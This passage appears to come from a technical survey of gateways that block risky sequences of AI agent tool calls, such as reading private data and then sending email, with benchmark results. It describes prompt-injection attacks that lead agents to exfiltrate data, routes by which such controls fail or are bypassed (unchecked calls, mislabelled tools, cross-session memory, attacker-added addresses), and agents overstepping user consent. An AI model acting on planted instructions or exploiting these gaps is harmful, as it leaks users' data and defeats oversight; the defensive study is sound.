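- **R** is the set of resources it may use, such as the customer database.
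- **A** is the set of action types it may take, such as read, update and send.
- **D** is the set of data classes it may handle, such as public and confidential.
- **X** is the set of prohibited pairs of action types, such as {read, send}.

A principal may have permission for both actions in a prohibited pair, but the two can't occur in the same session. This is the strict version of the rule. The pairs have no order, so sending also rules out later reading. Muruaga's software adds a separate list of ordered sequences.

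When one principal delegates work to another, the software combines the scope of the first with the scope that the second has for its role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the main agent's scope and its own role, along with every prohibition that appears in either. Suppose the main agent's scope prohibits {read, send} and the sub-agent's role prohibits {read, update}. The sub-agent has to obey both prohibitions, and so does any agent it passes work to. Because software outside the model computes the new scope, no agent can give a sub-agent more freedom than it has itself.

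A sub-agent also inherits its parent's history of actions. If the main agent has read a customer's record, a sub-agent can't send an email, even if it has read nothing itself. Muruaga does the same with budgets, which limit things like the number of irreversible actions and the cost of computing. A sub-agent inherits whatever its parent has already used, so an agent can't reset its budget by delegating.

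Muruaga's main result about sequences is the Composition Soundness theorem. It applies when every outcome a company wants to prohibit, such as a data leak, requires two particular action types to occur in the session. By the theorem, if X contains at least one such pair for each prohibited outcome, then no sequence of calls that the gateway admits can produce any of them.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the gateway admitted a sequence of calls that leaked a customer's record. The leak required a read and a send, and X contains {read, send}. When the gateway checked the later of these two calls, the type of the earlier one was already recorded, so the gateway must have refused the later call. That contradicts the assumption that it admitted both. The proof for ordered sequences is similar, but uses the call that would complete the forbidden sequence.

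The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses every call the agent proposes. No training against prompt injection can guarantee this. But the result relies heavily on the proof's assumptions, which is why the proof is so short. The theorem also covers only the pairs in X, so it gives no guarantee for pairs that the user's declared task has exempted.

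Muruaga's proofs are on paper, and a computer hasn't checked them. Proofs for some other systems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) guarantees that its monitor allows a call only if the call satisfies the written policy, provided that the monitor has accurate information and every call with consequences passes through it. Shivakumar and colleagues also proved their results about Agenra in Lean, but they still have to trust the ordinary Python code that translates the policy and connects the monitor to the tools. A checked proof rules out errors in the logic, but the company still has to make sure the premises are true.

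### Missed calls, wrong labels and incomplete lists

The first premise is that the gateway checks every call. Edjlali and colleagues set the same condition for their rule about files and connections. A program may have many ways to send a message, and Schneider warned that some may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The guarantee doesn't cover any that bypass the gateway.

This premise fails easily in current coding agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found limits on file access that applied only inside the tool that implemented them, so the agent could reach the same files by other means. It also found no restrictions on outgoing network traffic. A company can avoid these problems by giving the agent's computer no network access and no passwords except through the gateway. The company also has to check the agent's ordinary replies, which can leak data even though they aren't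 tool calls.

The agent must not be able to change the gateway's record. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for enforcing rules across many agents, keeps the session's state outside the agents' memory. It relies on what its own components have observed and doesn't accept an agent's explanation as evidence.

The theorem also assumes that the labels are right. If a label is missing, the theorem still holds for the labels, but it no longer guarantees anything about the data. In one of Muruaga's tests, for example, attacks succeeded through two kinds of data-exporting tools because his classifier had labelled them as writes.

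His model is more exposed to this problem than a gateway that can give a tool several labels, because it gives every tool exactly one action type and so can't record that `get_webpage` both reads and sends. Two calls to the same tool can also never form a prohibited pair, because a prohibited pair consists of two different types.

The list of prohibited pairs also has to be complete. Muruaga recommends that a company first list the types of action, then the outcomes it wants to prohibit, then the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each outcome, and finally calculate the share of these outcomes that its rules cover. A score of 1.0 means only that the rules cover the outcomes the company thought of. Muruaga's rules for office work scored 1.0, yet four attacks in his tests deleted files, because no rule prohibited deletion after reading. In another test, removing one pair raised the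 success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

A company that wants to prevent only leaks needs just one pair, retrieval followed by external effect, if private data enters the context only through tool calls. But a manager can paste a contract into the chat, and a developer can put customers' names in the agent's standing instructions. The agent then has private data while the gateway's set is still empty, so its first email goes out unchecked. Starting such a session with retrieval already in the set fixes this. SAMOS similarly lets the user declare a session high from the beginning.

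### Calls that overlap

The proof also assumes that the gateway handles calls one at a time. Agents often propose several calls at once, and sub-agents can work in parallel. If the gateway checks a read and a send at the same moment, it may find an empty set both times and admit both calls. The proof then fails at the step that requires the earlier call to be in the record already.

This isn't always dangerous. If an agent proposes a search and a fully written email together, it wrote the email before seeing the search results, so the email can't contain them. The risk arises when several agents exchange data, or when an outgoing call refers to a file whose contents can still change.

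The basic remedy is to have the gateway check one call and update the set before it checks the next. The tools can still run in parallel, so this adds little delay. It works only if the gateway adds labels when it admits a call, as in the pseudocode, not when the call finishes. This isn't enough for a call that sends a file by name, because another agent may change the file after the check.

According to *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), if two operations in a system with many agents depend on the same part of the policy's state, the system has to run them in order, reserve that state for one of them, or check again before the effect becomes final. Operations that share no policy state can proceed independently. Under the session rule, calls in the same session therefore have to wait for each other's checks, while calls in unrelated sessions don't.

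Where the company puts the check also matters. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns that a policy layer inside an agent framework, the software that runs the agent's loop, inherits any faults in how the framework handles parallel steps. A separate gateway can impose its own order on the calls.

### Data that leaves the session

When a session ends, the gateway clears its record of what the agent has read. This is safe only if the agent's context is cleared too, because otherwise the agent can send out what it read before. For Meta, a new session means a fresh context window. If the agent's context is cleared but the gateway's record isn't, the gateway will block harmless emails.

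Sub-agents raise this problem within a single task, because each may have its own context. *Access Control based on Execution History*, by Abadi and Fournet, describes a good model for handling them, in which a program's rights shrink according to all the code that has run so far. When a program splits into threads that run at the same time, each new thread starts with its parent's current rights. When two threads join, the resulting thread keeps only the rights that both had.

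For agents, this would mean that a sub-agent starts with a copy of its parent's labels. When the sub-agent reports back, the gateway merges the sub-agent's labels into the parent's, because the report may contain anything the sub-agent has read. Muruaga's single record for the whole session is simpler but blocks more. If one sub-agent reads customer data, another can't then send an email, even if the two never exchange any information.

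Separate sets are safe only if the sub-agents are isolated from each other. If two sub-agents can use the same folder, one can read what the other wrote there, just as Brewer and Nash's second analyst could read the oil company's figures in the bank's files. The gateway must then either count reading the folder as retrieval or give the sub-agents a common set. Abadi and Fournet likewise advised caution with memory that several threads can change.

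Long-term memory carries data between sessions in the same way. Many agents save notes and load them days later. A note may contain private data from a session that the gateway no longer has a record of, and Muruaga acknowledges that his model doesn't prevent such leaks. Edjlali and colleagues concluded in 1998 that a system must keep a program's history after the program ends, because several programs can together do what the rules forbid any one of them to do alone.

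Most agent security tests can't detect this failure. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that comes across an administrator's password while fixing a test database and uses it days later on the company's live system. Benchmarks usually clear the agent's memory between tasks, so the agent wouldn't have the password in the later session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) also found that existing defences and benchmarks cover only one session at a time. So a perfect score on such a benchmark is no evidence that a gateway protects an agent with long-term memory.

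The simplest remedy is to treat loading a note as retrieval. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how untrusted content influences an agent, treats reading from memory as a source of such content, like searching the web or reading email. But if the agent loads its notes at the start of every session, retrieval is always in the set from the start, and the agent can never send an email without an exception to the rule.

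The company could mark only the notes from sessions that contained private data, but if an assistant works with customer records all day, most of its notes would still be marked. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same problem with untrusted content. If every note inherits the worst label from its session, one excerpt from a web page makes most of that session's notes unavailable. AgentKernel instead labels each note by the note's own sources. This keeps more of the memory usable, but a note can get too mild a label if the software misjudges where its contents came from.

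## What the rule stops and what it costs in tests

A useful test of the session rule measures how many attacks it stops, how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, and how often the user has to approve something. Counting stopped attacks is not enough, because a gateway that refused every call would stop every attack but make the assistant useless.

### What a test has to count

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success rate as the share of attacked tasks in which the agent follows the planted instructions or does something unsafe. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share it completes when planted instructions are present.

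Attack success rate alone isn't enough to judge a defence. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a program that looks for injected text cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%. But it also cut benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, from 83.0% to 41.5%.

AgentDojo has four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and the chat program Slack) and 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack. The agent works through each task, so the benchmark can measure both attack success and utility. InjecAgent, another common benchmark, has 1,054 cases in which the earlier tool calls are already written out, and it checks only whether the attack goes ahead. The agent doesn't complete the user's task, so InjecAgent can't measure utility, and a gateway that refused everything would get a perfect score.

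Shavit reports false alarms both per call and per task because the two rates can be very different. If a rule wrongly refuses 2% of calls, independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a ten-call task is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

AgentDojo's scoring can also mislead when a gateway blocks tool calls. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compared the benchmark's verdicts with the calls that actually ran. In the Slack suite, AgentDojo reported that 10.5% of attacks succeeded against a Llama-based agent, but none of them got a harmful change past the gateway. AgentDojo counts some goals as met based only on the agent's written answer, and it also counts some calls that the agent attempted but never completed.

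### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their session guard by taking 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and working out where the guard would have paused to ask the user. Of these runs, 1,046 came from AgentDojo and the rest from tau-squared-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In total, 1,209 runs were benign and 949 contained a planted attack.

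The attack had succeeded in 47 of those 949 runs. Waghmare and Sufi could tie the success to a particular call in 29 of the 47. The table shows how many of these calls each rule would have paused, and how many approvals it would have required in the benign runs.

| Rule | Attack calls paused (of 29) | Approvals requested in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
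| Ask according to a simple read/write split | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Variant: web visits count as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Variant: every web visit counts as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard catches 29 attacks, 11 more than the read/write rule, with nine extra prompts. The gain comes from labelling web fetches as a possible way for data to leave. All 11 attacks are in the Slack suite, and coverage falls back to 18 when web visits count as ordinary reads. Treating every web visit as irreversible, whatever the agent did earlier, also catches 29 attacks, but with seven more prompts than the guard. Tracking what the session has read therefore avoids seven prompts but catches no additional attacks.

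A rule that requires approval for every write already covers every email, so the gateway doesn't need to track whether the agent has read anything. Tracking reads would matter more in a gateway that allows emails without approval until the agent first reads private data.

The guard's net increase of nine prompts came entirely from AgentDojo's 97 benign runs, where it prompted 85 times and the read/write rule 76 times. In the Slack suite, the guard prompted 47 times and the read/write rule 34 times, a difference of 38%. The customer-service runs account for 1,819 of the guard's 1,904 prompts, and the two prompted equally often there. The overall rise of 0.5% therefore badly understates the increase in the one setting where the guard caught more attacks.

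Both rules interrupt users often. Each triggers about 1.6 approval requests per benign run, so an account manager who gave the assistant forty such tasks a day would get about 63. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without an approval request under the guard and 118 under the read/write rule.

The score of 29 out of 29 leaves out 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't trace to a tool call. Shavit had a similar problem in his tests and counted such attacks as not stopped. If those 18 are counted the same way, the guard covers 62% of the successful attacks and the read/write rule covers 38%.

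A replay also can't show what would have happened after the pause. Shavit states the usual assumption that the gateway withholds the flagged call and the agent finds no other route. Waghmare and Sufi's guard asks the user by default, so their result also assumes that the user says no.

### Inserting the attack call

If the model ignores a planted message, the gateway has nothing to block, so the test doesn't show whether the gateway works. In 609 AgentDojo pairings, Muruaga therefore let Claude Haiku 4.5 make its first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call himself to simulate a hijacked model.

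| Kind of attack | Success without his defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration, across the four suites | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting a file | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some inserted attacks failed even without a defence because their preconditions weren't met. For example, the agent might not yet have read the data the attack needed.

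The sequence rule was only partly responsible for blocking the attacks. Muruaga's gateway makes six checks, including whether a call fits the user's declared task. Prohibited pairs alone blocked the thefts by email in the travel suite and by bank transfer in the banking suite, as well as posts to outside web pages from Slack. Private Slack messages needed a rule about longer sequences. In the office suite, three checks overlapped. One Slack attack only made the agent fetch a web page. The sequence rule again missed the fetch, but the check against the declared task blocked it.

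Eighteen of the 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14, the attacker's call was the same type as the calls the task needed. Twelve of these created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled transaction. Muruaga counts all 14 as manipulation, although a calendar invitation to an outsider can also leak data. The other four were the file deletions that his list of prohibited pairs had missed.

He also ran the rules against InjecAgent, where they blocked all 544 data-stealing cases. This was almost guaranteed, because stealing data means reading something and then sending it, and the rules prohibit that combination. The result mainly confirms that he had labelled these tools correctly. Of the 510 cases in which the attack does direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded. These attacks need only one call, which the agent has permission to make, so a rule about combinations of calls can't block them.

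The inserted call always came immediately after the first legitimate one, but an attacker could spread calls over many turns and learn from each refusal. Muruaga wrote 24 attack variants to probe for such weaknesses, and the gateway blocked 23. The one that got through read the data in one session and sent it in another.

### Tasks left unfinished

To measure the rule's drawbacks, Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on all 949 AgentDojo pairings. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every call that needed a human's approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated human approved any call whose only problem was the missing approval. In both settings, the gateway blocked calls that broke a sequence rule.

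| Suite | Tasks completed without the defence | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all pairings, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. The drop varied widely by type of task. Completion barely fell on travel tasks, but it fell 13 points on Slack tasks even when a human approved every request.

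These figures measure utility under attack, since every pairing includes planted instructions. They also include the utility lost to all six checks, so they probably overstate the loss from the sequence rule alone.

Each suite also needed its own configuration. For office work, Muruaga sorted 32 tools into eight types of action and wrote seven prohibited pairs and eight longer sequences. Slack needed six types, three pairs and two sequences for 11 tools. Each suite also had its own keywords for inferring the user's intent. Before the final runs, he tested the configurations and fixed programming faults and impractical policies, leaving only the losses he considered genuine trade-offs. A company setting up the rule for its own tools would have to do the same tuning, and its first configuration would probably block more work than his final ones did.

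Progent, a simpler kind of defence, did equally well on this benchmark. Muruaga compared it with his gateway, using hand-written Progent policies and the same model, and no attack succeeded against either. In the two suites he reports, Progent completed slightly more tasks, with 59.7% against 58.8% in banking and 88.5% against 86.7% in office work. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) class Progent among the engines that judge each call in isolation. If a well-written policy with no memory of earlier calls can stop every AgentDojo attack, the benchmark gives little evidence that such memory is necessary.

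### Unsafe combinations of permitted calls

Ravindran and Deochake tested memory more directly. Their ToolGuardian software vets tools before use and, during a task, decides whether an agent may make a particular call. They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. With its full set of rules, ToolGuardian decided all 20 correctly.

They then removed the rules about combinations from one version of the software, a conventional program of hand-written checks. It still handled all the single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer workflows. It had the same facts about the tools as before, but no instruction to connect an earlier read with a later send.

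One case uses two non-malicious tools, a database reader and a GitHub project-management client. ToolGuardian admits both because neither can both read sensitive records and contact outside systems. The agent reads database records and then updates a project item on GitHub. The task allows each step, but ToolGuardian blocks the workflow because a sensitive read comes before an external update and nobody has declared an exception for that flow.

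This rule, like the plain session rule, does not check what the update contains. If the agent had read the database to check a repair and then only marked the GitHub item "done", ToolGuardian would have blocked that update too.

Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules. The 20 correct answers therefore show that the software does what they intended, but provide little evidence about workflows they hadn't thought of. The ablation is more informative, though "half" is a very rough figure with eight cases.

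### Refusing work that leaks nothing

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) built a benchmark for MCP software with 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows. Two gateways that check permissions call by call stopped all 18 violations and completed all 25 workflows. Liu then strengthened one of them with the engine from *ChainCaps* (2026), which restricts where an agent may send data after it has used a sensitive source.

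The stronger gateway also stopped all 18, but it completed only 24 workflows. It blocked the agent from sending a partner a meeting summary because the agent had earlier read an unrelated calendar. But after the agent had read personal data, the stronger gateway also stopped it from copying that data into a workspace file. The weaker gateways allowed this leak, which was outside the main set of 18.

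Liu's next experiment, on real MCP servers with every call fixed in advance, shows how much the low refusal rate of one in 25 depends on the choice of workflows. It included a session budget that works much like the session rule. Once the agent has read something sensitive, it can no longer write to the file or web address used in the test.

| Workflow | Permission check on each call | Session budget |
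|---|---|---|
| Copy an internal note to a file | Completed | Completed |
| Send a public page to a web address | Completed | Completed |
| Save a secret in a permitted private file | Completed | Refused |
| Read a secret, then write an unrelated note to a file | Completed | Refused |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note to a web address | Completed | Refused |
| Read a secret, then send it to a web address | Leaked | Blocked |
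| Copy a secret that has no label to a file | Leaked | Leaked |

The budget refused three of the five legitimate workflows, and ChainCaps's own software refused the same three. *ChainCaps* reports that the software completed between 96% and 100% of 26 benign tasks, depending on the model. These results are compatible because a session rule blocks almost no legitimate work if few tasks read something private before sending something else. In a job like the account manager's, nearly every message follows a look at a customer's record, so the rule blocks a great deal.

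The last row confirms that the protection depends heavily on the labels. Neither the permission checks nor the budget stopped the secret when it was unlabelled or when Liu gave it the wrong label.

### A monitor for shell commands

Tether, a monitor from Sistla and colleagues, is for coding agents that work through shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back the command's network requests. It records which files and addresses the command uses, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It labels individual files as well as the agent's context, so it combines a session rule with data tracking.

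Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work. Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor blocked, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign runs in which it blocked something.

| Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
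| Both | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

The comparison was Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, to review commands. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and had a false-positive rate of 9.7%. Giving it Tether's policy in writing reduced the false-positive rate to 3.5%, but also reduced the share of harmful runs it caught to 89.2%.

Most of Tether's 74 false alarms had little to do with sequences. Fifty came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven from contact with undeclared hosts. The other 17 came from a mistake typical of the session rule. A command that searches every file on the disk also opens the secret ones, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked its later actions.

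The perfect recall covers only runs in which Tether could observe and model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database operations, for example. They also left out attacks that can be recognised only from their content, such as harmful code in a file that the agent may edit. Tether could detect many of the excluded runs and prompt the user about them, but it can't determine what happened in them.

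The false-positive rate would probably also be higher on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers developed the policy by testing drafts on recorded benchmark runs and revising the rules until they no longer blocked too much benign work.

Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor with these rates raises one true alarm and about 47 false ones.

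### What changes with the model

Some of these results would be the same with any model. When Muruaga inserts an attack call, or Liu fixes every step in advance, the gateway's decision depends only on its labels, its rules and the calls so far. The InjecAgent results and the decisions of ToolGuardian's fixed rules don't depend on the model either. Different tools or rules would change all of these results.

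Task completion and the number of approval prompts depend on the model, because the model chooses the calls. An agent that opens three customer records when one would do is more likely to trigger the rule. After a refusal, an agent may give up or find a permitted way to finish. The approval counts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the completion rates from Claude Sonnet 4.6 are therefore poor predictors of results for current agents, which often take on much longer tasks. In a longer session, the rule can block more messages after a private read.

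The results of live attack tests depend most on the model. Liu ran GPT-6.1 Sol on 24 AgentDojo tasks with planted attacks. The planted text reached the model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted what the attacker wanted, with or without a gateway. DeepSeek V4 Pro acted on some attacks. Four succeeded without a gateway, and the two gateways blocked all ten harmful calls it attempted through them.

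In a follow-up with three other models, an attacker program rewrote its message after a failed first attempt. None of the models tried to carry out the attack in 209 completed trials, so the test can't show whether a gateway protects anyone. It can still measure how much a gateway reduces success on tasks without an attack. The models succeeded in 68 of 69 such sessions with no gateway, 60 of 68 with one gateway and 59 of 67 with the other. Both gateways used strict permissions for each call, so the drop of about ten percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the session rule.

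Fixed attacks can also make a defence seem more effective than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new injections for ten defences and found that attacks often succeeded at well above the rate for AgentDojo's standard messages. Some defences built into the system around the model still helped. A session rule should be among the more robust of these, because it depends only on the tool calls and not on a message's wording.

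Attacks are also harder to block when they use the same tools as the task. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that remembers earlier calls, assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent and can make any sequence of calls the policy allows. Under that assumption, it blocked 93% to 95% of the 949 AgentDojo attacks. A simple list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%, so most of these attacks used a tool that the task didn't need. In the Toolathlon benchmark, attacks use the same tools as the task, as the theft in workflow B does. *Sapien* blocked 64.6% of those 212 attacks, and the list blocked 32.4%. The session rule would face the same difficulty once a company allowed exceptions for emails like the quote in workflow A.

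No real user answered a prompt in any of these experiments. Muruaga's simulated human approved every call that needed only approval, which helps utility but assumes users never lose patience. The replay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs counts an attack as covered whenever the user would have been prompted, which assumes users notice every attack. A manager who gets 63 prompts a day might be neither that patient nor that attentive. If they approve every prompt, the session guard stops none of the 29 attacks.

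## Exceptions for legitimate work

Office workers routinely look something up and then tell someone about it. The session rule blocks this sequence, so a company that adopts the rule soon needs exceptions, which are explicit permissions for flows the rule would otherwise block. The account manager, for example, needs one for the first quote of the day.

Better labels can't reliably separate the theft in workflow B from legitimate work, because both can use the same three tools in the same order. If a customer asks for a quote by email, the agent opens the request with `read_email`, looks up the price with `search_crm` and answers with `send_email`, which is also the sequence in the theft. A rule that counts retrievals could distinguish the theft from the quote in workflow A, which has one fewer retrieval, but not from a quote requested by email.

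A rule that uses only the sequence of labels must make the same decision for both workflows, because both now produce retrieval, retrieval, external effect. It can't allow the quote without also allowing the theft. Adding labels for private data or untrusted content doesn't help if they are attached to the tools, because both workflows use the same tools.

An exception therefore has to use other information, such as the recipient or the user's request, or keep the private data out of the session.

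| Exception | What it adds to the labels | Who has to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations | The recipient | Whoever manages the company's contacts |
| A named flow between particular tools | The tools' arguments and the purpose | A policy author, together with the owner of the data |
| Permission from the user's request | What the user asked for before the agent read anything from outside | The developers of the software that interprets requests |
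| Removal of sensitive fields | Which data can reach the message | The developers of the sending tool or filter |
| A fresh session | A history with no private read in it | Whoever decides what crosses into the new session |
| Approval of one call | A person's judgement of that call | That person, every time |

### Approved destinations

An allow-list of recipients is the simplest exception, and Waghmare and Sufi's session guard has one built in. A coding agent needs a list of places as well as people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a list for Auto Mode, Claude Code's language-model reviewer. Each company can list the web domains, storage and code-hosting accounts that count as inside its boundary. By default, only the code repository the user is working in counts as inside.

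If the account manager's list contains customers' addresses, the gateway allows the quote in workflow A and blocks the theft in workflow B, because the stranger isn't on the list. However, the agent can then send any customer's data to any other customer, whether by mistake or because a customer planted instructions to do so.

An attacker could also add an address to the approved list. If the gateway takes approved addresses from the customer database, the attacker could have the agent add a contact with `update_crm`, which the session rule allows because it is only a mutation, and then email the customer list to that contact. To prevent this, the company has to keep the approved list somewhere the agent can't write, or have a person confirm each new address.

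### A named flow, written out in full

A company can instead permit one particular flow. In Ravindran and Deochake's ToolGuardian, the rule against sending after a sensitive read doesn't apply if the workflow has a named exception. Evaluating the rules took almost no computing time, and most of the work was the policy author's, who had to write the rules, define the exceptions and check the resulting decisions.

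Naming the two tools isn't enough here, because workflow B uses `search_crm` and `send_email` too. The exception needs conditions on what the agent read and where the message is going. For quotes, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | One customer's record, from `search_crm`. The session may also have read that customer's own messages, but nothing else private |
| Destination | `send_email` to the contact address in that record, with no other recipients |
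| Data fields | Contact name, products, list price and agreed discount |
| Purpose | Answering a request for a quote |
| Owner | The head of sales |
| Expiry | March 5, 2027, unless the owner renews it |

The gateway can check most of these entries by comparing the customer number and address across calls. It can enforce the data fields by requiring that the `search_crm` call request only those four. If the agent fetches the whole record, it may also receive an internal note about the lowest price the company would accept, and the labels don't show whether the email reveals it. The purpose is harder to check because it appears only in the user's request, but recording it helps the owner decide whether to renew the exception.

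Workflow A passes under this exception, including the version that begins with the customer's email. The theft fails both the source and destination conditions. A dishonest customer can still plant instructions, but can obtain only the permitted fields of its own record. The agent needs to find the request with a search that returns only that customer's messages, because if it opens the whole inbox, it has read other people's messages and can't send the quote.

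This is fiddly, and a busy administrator may prefer to write "allow all email to customers". Suppose the agent then confuses two customers, Northgate and Northfield. It reads Northfield's record and emails Northfield's discount to Northgate. The gateway allows the email because Northgate is a customer. It would also allow the email if Northgate had planted a request for its competitor's prices.

With *n* customers, the narrow exception permits *n* pairings of a record with a recipient, and the broad one permits *n*². For 500 customers, the narrow exception permits 500 pairings and the broad one permits 250,000, including 249,500 in which one customer receives another's data.

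### Permission from the user's request

In workflow B, the manager never asked for an email to a stranger. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, base an exception on whether the user asked for the action. Their gateway turns the user's request into a certificate, a short-lived record of what the request justifies. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may touch, the limits on their effects, and the user and session it belongs to. Only the user's own message can create this permission. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory may inform the plan but can't add to the certificate.

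The gateway uses the certificate first to hide the tools that the request doesn't need, and then to check the arguments of each call. If the user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50, a call with an amount of 2,350 fails. If the user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records, the certificate doesn't authorize the agent to export anything.

In workflow A, the manager's request to send Northgate a quote justifies reading Northgate's record and sending one message to its contact. In workflow B, the manager might only have asked what was in the inbox, so the certificate doesn't cover sending any email.

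Open-ended requests are harder. Zhu and Wang's example is a user who asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves. A single certificate for the whole task would let the agent delete things while it was still searching. Their gateway issues one certificate for finding and showing the records, and a second for the deletion once the user has chosen. An account manager who says "answer everyone who wants a quote" would similarly need to confirm the recipients after the agent had found them.

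Even if the software misreads the request, the certificate can only narrow what the company's fixed policy permits. But the software must read the request correctly to keep the agent within it. Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with real models, and no unsafe action took effect, but the system accepted between 9% and 27% of unsafe actions as drafts awaiting review. When they applied stricter certificates to the recorded trials, this removed the drafts but also a good deal of useful work. In a separate test, they wrote the correct certificates themselves, and 14% of harmless tasks still ended with a question to the user instead of a result. All the tasks were synthetic, so these rates are only a rough guide to what would happen in an office.

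Anthropic had the same difficulty with real sessions. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so planted text in those results can't reach it. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, but it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

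A request usually specifies the recipient more precisely than the content. If the manager asks for an email to Northgate, the certificate permits it, but the agent can still include Northfield's discount unless something else limits what it has read.

### Removing data, or never reading it

Suppose the company gives the agent a new tool, `send_quote`, that accepts only a customer number and product codes. The tool looks up the price and address itself and fills in a fixed template. The agent writes no free text, so it can't use the tool to send the customer list to a stranger. At worst, an attacker could make the agent send a customer an unwanted quote or hide a little information in the choice of products. The company can safely exempt this tool from the session rule, though the manager can no longer include a personal note at the end and a developer has to keep the template up to date.

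Filtering an ordinary email is less reliable. In workflow A, the price is sensitive, but it is also the point of the message. A filter that deletes prices ruins the quote, and one that keeps them can't identify whose price it is. Asking the agent for a summary is even less reliable, because a hijacked agent can put anything in the summary, and one that hasn't been hijacked may still include a detail that it shouldn't.

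Starting a fresh session also works, mainly for messages that don't need private data. After a morning of looking up records, the manager can open a new session and have the agent email the public price list, because the new context holds nothing private. But the quote in workflow A needs Northgate's discount. If the manager types the discount into the new session, they have chosen what to carry over, though the gateway must account for the possibility that the request contains private data. If the agent leaves a note for the new session, reading it counts as retrieval and the rule blocks the email again.

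### Asking a person

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of untrusted input, private access and the power to act, leads to the same choices. Meta works through the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot. A spam message tells the bot to gather the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. A developer can prevent this in any of three ways:

- The bot reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
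- The bot has no access to private data, for example because it runs in a test environment.
- The bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a human has checked the draft.

An account manager has to answer strangers, who may become customers, and has to quote private prices, so only the third option remains. If each call needs approval, the manager opens the draft in workflow A, sees Northgate's address and the right price, and approves it. In workflow B, the manager sees a list of customers addressed to someone unknown and refuses.

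This works only if the manager reads the draft. Meta says the design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects problems with agents that run in the background, where a human check may be disruptive or useless.

The evidence on how people respond to permission prompts is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

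Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

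The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product. Even if real users were several times as careful, they might still miss a large share of such commands.

Prompts also fail because they don't show what the user would be allowing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in the script.

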